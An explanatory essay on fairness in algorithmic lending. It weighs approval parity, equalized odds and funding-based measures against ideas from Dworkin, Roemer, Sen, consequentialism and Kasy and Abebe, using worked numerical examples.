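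Jo and colleagues also show that a policy may have to consider group membership explicitly to equalize outcomes. A United States lender that considered race or sex would risk a claim of disparate treatment. Their proofs assume that the resource never hurts people on average, which is more plausible for housing than for debt.

### Requests as choices

Defenders of the lender in the example can argue that it has nothing to correct, because it lent every approved applicant the amount they asked for and its error rates were the same for both groups. To equalize the sums, it would have to lend group B less, which would penalize people for having larger plans, or lend group A more, which would burden people with debt they did not want.

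The philosopher Ronald Dworkin provided a foundation for this view in his 1981 essays *What Is Equality?* He argued that a society committed to equality should not give extra money to someone who has cultivated expensive tastes and so needs more to be as satisfied as everyone else. He held that people are owed equal resources and are responsible for the ambitions they pursue with them.

Loans fit this argument well in one respect, because borrowers pay for what they take. Group B pays interest on $20,000 and group A on $10,000. Dworkin considers a division of resources equal if no one would prefer someone else's bundle to their own. If an applicant in group A could have borrowed $20,000 on the same terms but asked for $10,000, she has no reason to envy a borrower in group B.

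But the argument depends on people starting with equal resources. In Dworkin's thought experiment, shipwreck survivors bid for an island's goods with equal numbers of clamshells. If group A asks for $10,000 because it earns half as much as group B, its members may well prefer group B's combination of income and credit. Dworkin's argument then justifies only the part of the gap that would remain if the two groups were equally wealthy.

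Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, connects this debate to the choice of statistical controls. Requiring equal treatment among people who share certain characteristics resembles ideas of Dworkin and the economist John Roemer. Kasy notes considerable controversy over which characteristics are legitimate sources of inequality. An analyst who controls for the amount applicants request in effect holds them responsible for it.

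Roemer himself compares people who hold the same rank within their groups, such as a woman whose request is larger than 70 percent of women's requests and a man whose request is larger than 70 percent of men's. He treats differences within a group as choices, and differences between the groups' typical requests as circumstances that people did not choose. By this standard, the whole difference between $10,000 and $20,000 is a circumstance. A defender of the lender can object that the groups may value things differently. If women are more cautious about debt, for example, that need not be a disadvantage for which anyone owes them compensation.

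### Requests shaped by low expectations

A request can also be a poor guide to what someone would want under better conditions. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), described how people stop wanting what they cannot have. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have long been poor often learn to want little, so getting what they want does not show that they are doing well. A woman who receives the full amount of the small loan she requested may have given up on a larger business years earlier.

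Sen proposed looking at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. In lending, that could mean asking whether women and men are equally able to start and run a business that supports them. The size of the loan would matter only as one means to that end. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of studies of what people consider fair, reports a complaint that machine-learning research had not adequately addressed equality of resources or of capability.

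Low expectations can reduce a loan request in two ways, which need different remedies. An applicant may ask for less than she wants because she expects the lender to cut her request. The lender could correct this by telling applicants the most it would lend them before they name a sum. If women's requests then rose toward men's, that would be evidence that expectations had held them down. Low expectations can also lead an applicant to stop wanting a larger business. She might ask for 1,200 reais even after hearing that she could have 3,000, so telling her the limit would not reveal the problem.

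The best reply to this position is that it can be used to dismiss any modest request as not what the borrower really wants. A lender or regulator who assumes that women want larger loans may be overruling people who have judged their own risks correctly, and the delayed-impact model shows how extra credit can harm them. Even where expectations did shape the requests, that is a reason to offer group A more but does not justify lending group B less.

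### Judging lending by its consequences

Consequentialists hold that only outcomes matter, so they would judge a lending policy by what happens to everyone it affects. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write that approval parity and equal error rates imply "a severely restricted form of consequentialism". A lender that judges its policy by either measure considers only the applicants and the immediate decision, and values only one statistic. A loan might pay for an education that benefits a whole family or lead to financial ruin, but either way it counts as one approval.

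On this view, equal funding has no value in itself either. Cutting group B's approvals to 250 would help nobody in group A, so only some further benefit, such as less resentment between the groups, could justify the cut. Card and Smith also argue that efforts should go to those who are worst off, because money helps people less the more they have. That would favor group A if it is poorer and larger loans would help its members.

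Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, turn this approach into a procedure. The people concerned first state their preferences among the possible results. For instance, they may want both loans to go to those most likely to repay and similar lending rates across neighborhoods. An algorithm then searches for the policy that best satisfies these preferences. In the example, refusing one approved applicant in group B narrows the gap in credit per applicant by $20. Someone who wants to close the $5,000 gap this way has to decide whether each $20 reduction is worth refusing a person with a 90 percent chance of repaying.

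However, a consequentialist needs a forecast as well as current repayment data, because a calculation based on today's applicants can be misleading. Lending to a slightly risky applicant can pay off when the borrower returns as a safer customer. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that in such cases, a policy that gives fairness a small weight relative to profit can become worse over time than one that gives it a larger weight, even if each was the best policy for its weight on current data.

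The need for forecasts is also the position's main weakness. Card and Smith acknowledge that nobody can measure well-being reliably enough to compare it between people, and that longer-range predictions are less certain. A lender that refused loans for applicants' own good could also use its forecasts as an excuse to refuse people it did not want to serve. For these reasons, some consequentialists prefer following simple rules that work well on the whole to calculating the consequences in each case. An approval-rate test that outsiders can check might be such a rule, even if it sometimes gives the wrong result.

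### Who chooses the objective

Kasy and Abebe object to the usual measures because they take the decision maker's goal as the standard of fairness. Equalized odds and predictive parity both compare people by whether they would repay, which is what the lender cares about. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly and maximized its profits would satisfy both, whatever had made one group less able to repay. Kasy later proved that a lender close to maximum profit approximately satisfies them too. For example, if a lender makes 20 mistakes among 2,000 applicants, and each group has 500 people who would repay, the groups' true positive rates can differ by at most 4 percentage points.

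Kasy and Abebe propose examining how a decision rule changes inequality in the whole population, within groups as well as between them. They tested this with the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, comparing scores adjusted in Black defendants' favor, the actual scores and perfectly accurate ones. Predictive parity improved at each step, but the estimated gap in average jail time between Black and white defendants grew from about 12 days with the adjusted scores to 23 with the perfect ones. The range covering the middle half of all defendants' jail times widened from 24 to 60 days. These figures depend on the strong assumption that the recorded facts about defendants are enough to isolate the effect of the scores on jail time.

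"Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making" also asks who has the power to choose the objective. To measure this, it calculates how much weight each person's welfare would need for the decisions to be the best ones. Suppose a loan costs $400 to provide to either of two people. The lender approves the one who would gain $500 and refuses the one who would gain $2,000. The approval makes sense only if a dollar of benefit to the first person is worth at least 80 cents (400/500). The refusal makes sense only if a dollar of benefit to the second is worth at most 20 cents (400/2,000). The lender is therefore acting as if the first person's welfare mattered at least four times as much, although it may simply be following expected profit.

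In *The Means of Prediction*, Kasy (2025) extends the argument about power to AI in general, arguing that its owners determine what it is for. In lending, this criticism also applies to the proposed replacement measures. If the lender chooses among dollars, square roots and shares of the request, it can pick the measure it already passes.

The best reply is that borrowers also have a stake in repayment. A longer jail term is bad for the defendant however accurate the score is, but a loan that someone cannot repay often hurts the borrower as well as the lender. Refusing it can therefore benefit both, though their break-even points differ. Kasy and Abebe do not propose abandoning fairness measures altogether, and Kasy suggests that one could give some weight to both the lender's profits and the welfare of the people affected.

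### Who should correct the gap

Part of this dispute is about why group A's members asked for $10,000. If that is what their plans cost, both Dworkin's followers and most consequentialists would see little to correct. But even someone who holds people responsible for their choices could blame the lender if a loan officer had discouraged them from asking for more.

When the cause is unequal wealth, the parties disagree about who should act. A lender can argue that it did not create the inequality and that taxes and public spending should correct it. It can also point out that acting alone may achieve little, because the 250 people it refuses in group B can apply to a competitor, and total credit to each group may hardly change. Kasy and Abebe criticize fairness measures for covering only the decisions inside one algorithm, and a rule requiring equal funding at a single lender has the same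 limitation.

A government could help group A without taking loans from group B. In the textbook example where a default costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns, the lender needs an 86 percent chance of repayment to break even. A public guarantee covering half of each loss would lower that to 75 percent, which is still above the two-thirds chance at which borrowers in the delayed-impact model begin to gain. Taxpayers would bear the cost. The guarantee would not help people whose incomes are too low to support larger payments, who might be better served by grants or higher wages.

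Card and Smith note that banks will react to any legislation by pursuing their own interests within the letter of the law. For example, a bank required to equalize credit per applicant could stop offering loans above $10,000, or advertise less to people likely to request them.

### Refusing people who would repay

The disagreement is sharpest over whether a lender may turn away good borrowers to make groups more equal. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) calls a policy Pareto dominated if at least one person prefers a feasible alternative and no one considers it worse. Cutting group B's approvals to 250 seems clearly dominated, since the original policy was better for group B and the lender and no worse for group A. The cut falls outside the definition only if someone values equality between the groups for its own sake. Critics of the cut would reply that this preference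 does not justify refusing a loan to someone who would repay it.

In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues similarly argue that the standard measures often worsen outcomes for marginalized people and can leave every group worse off. Kasy and Abebe give a numerical example with two groups of equal size, one with equal numbers of people scoring 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the other with equal numbers scoring 1 and 2. A decision maker selects everyone who scores at least 1, so those selected average 2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. If a rule requires equal averages, the decision maker refuses everyone in the second group who scores 1. Each person's outcome is their score, plus 1 if they are selected. Average welfare, measured as the square root of each outcome, falls from 1.43 to 1.33 under the rule.

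The loss can be much larger when the number of loans is fixed. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) shows that requiring equal true positive rates can then waste almost all of a resource. Suppose a lender can make 100 loans and has two groups of 1,000 applicants, with 100 in each group who would repay. It knows exactly which applicants would repay in the first group but has no useful information about the second.

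| Rule | Loans to first group | Loans to second group | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most repaid loans | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Equal true positive rates | 9 | 91 | 18 |
| Equal approval rates | 50 | 50 | 55 |

The lender has to make ten loans in the second group to reach one good borrower. Equal true positive rates therefore require it to lend most of its money to the group it knows least about, where most of the borrowers default. Bachmat and Livni Navon propose proportional fairness, which maximizes the product of the groups' success rates. In this example, it gives each group 50 loans, as approval parity does. They prove that the loss from proportional fairness is always limited, unlike the loss from equal true positive rates.

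Someone who supports a correction can reply that lending only to the first group would leave the lender without the repayment records it needs to learn about the second. Getting that information may justify some of the 45 lost repayments. But this argument supports lending to people the lender is unsure about, not refusing group B's borrowers in the original example, where the lender predicts repayment equally well in both groups.

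### Where approval and error rates still work

Measures based on money can miss exclusion that approval rates reveal. Suppose 10 people in group A request $90,000 each and 90 request $10,000 each. The lender approves only the 10 large requests, granting $900,000 of the $1.8 million requested. In group B, 100 people request $20,000 each, and the lender approves half of them. Both groups receive 50 percent of the money they requested, and credit per applicant is similar, at $9,000 in group A and $10,000 in group B. But the lender has approved only 10 percent of applicants in group A, compared with 50 percent in group B. The adverse impact ratio is therefore 0.2, which would prompt an investigation.

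Getting a loan at all may also matter more than getting a larger one. If benefit grows with the square root of the amount, the first $10,000 adds 100 units of benefit and the next $10,000 adds about 41. Kasy places approval parity between measures that serve the decision maker's goals and true equality of welfare, because under it a lender cannot justify unequal treatment by differences in repayment. Grazioso and colleagues add that approval parity suits cases where repayment data are missing or untrustworthy.

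The objection about loan amounts doesn't apply to products of a fixed size. If every approved customer gets a card with a $500 limit, credit per applicant is $500 times the approval rate, so approval parity and equal funding are the same requirement. The true positive rate is also the share of the money requested by creditworthy applicants that the lender grants, so equalized odds compares the lender's mistakes in dollars as well as in numbers of people.

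The false positive rate can matter most when the danger is too much lending. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) discusses a published decision tree for choosing a measure. For someone who wants equal access to credit, the tree leads to approval parity, which can cause the harm described in the delayed-impact model. Other answers to the tree's questions lead to equal false positive rates, which is the right measure for preventing that harm, according to the paper. Wanting to help a disadvantaged group therefore does not settle which measure to use.

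A lender that uses approval parity also has to check it at more than one threshold, because the threshold changes as the money available for loans changes (De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues, 2025, *Decision-Centric Fairness*). Two groups might have equal approval rates when the lender requires a score of 0.7 and unequal rates when it requires 0.8. De Vos and colleagues train models to keep the groups' scores similar across the range of thresholds the lender might use. They do not constrain lower scores, because a difference between groups at 0.3 affects nobody's loan if the lender never approves anyone below 0.7, and forcing those scores to match could make the predictions less accurate.
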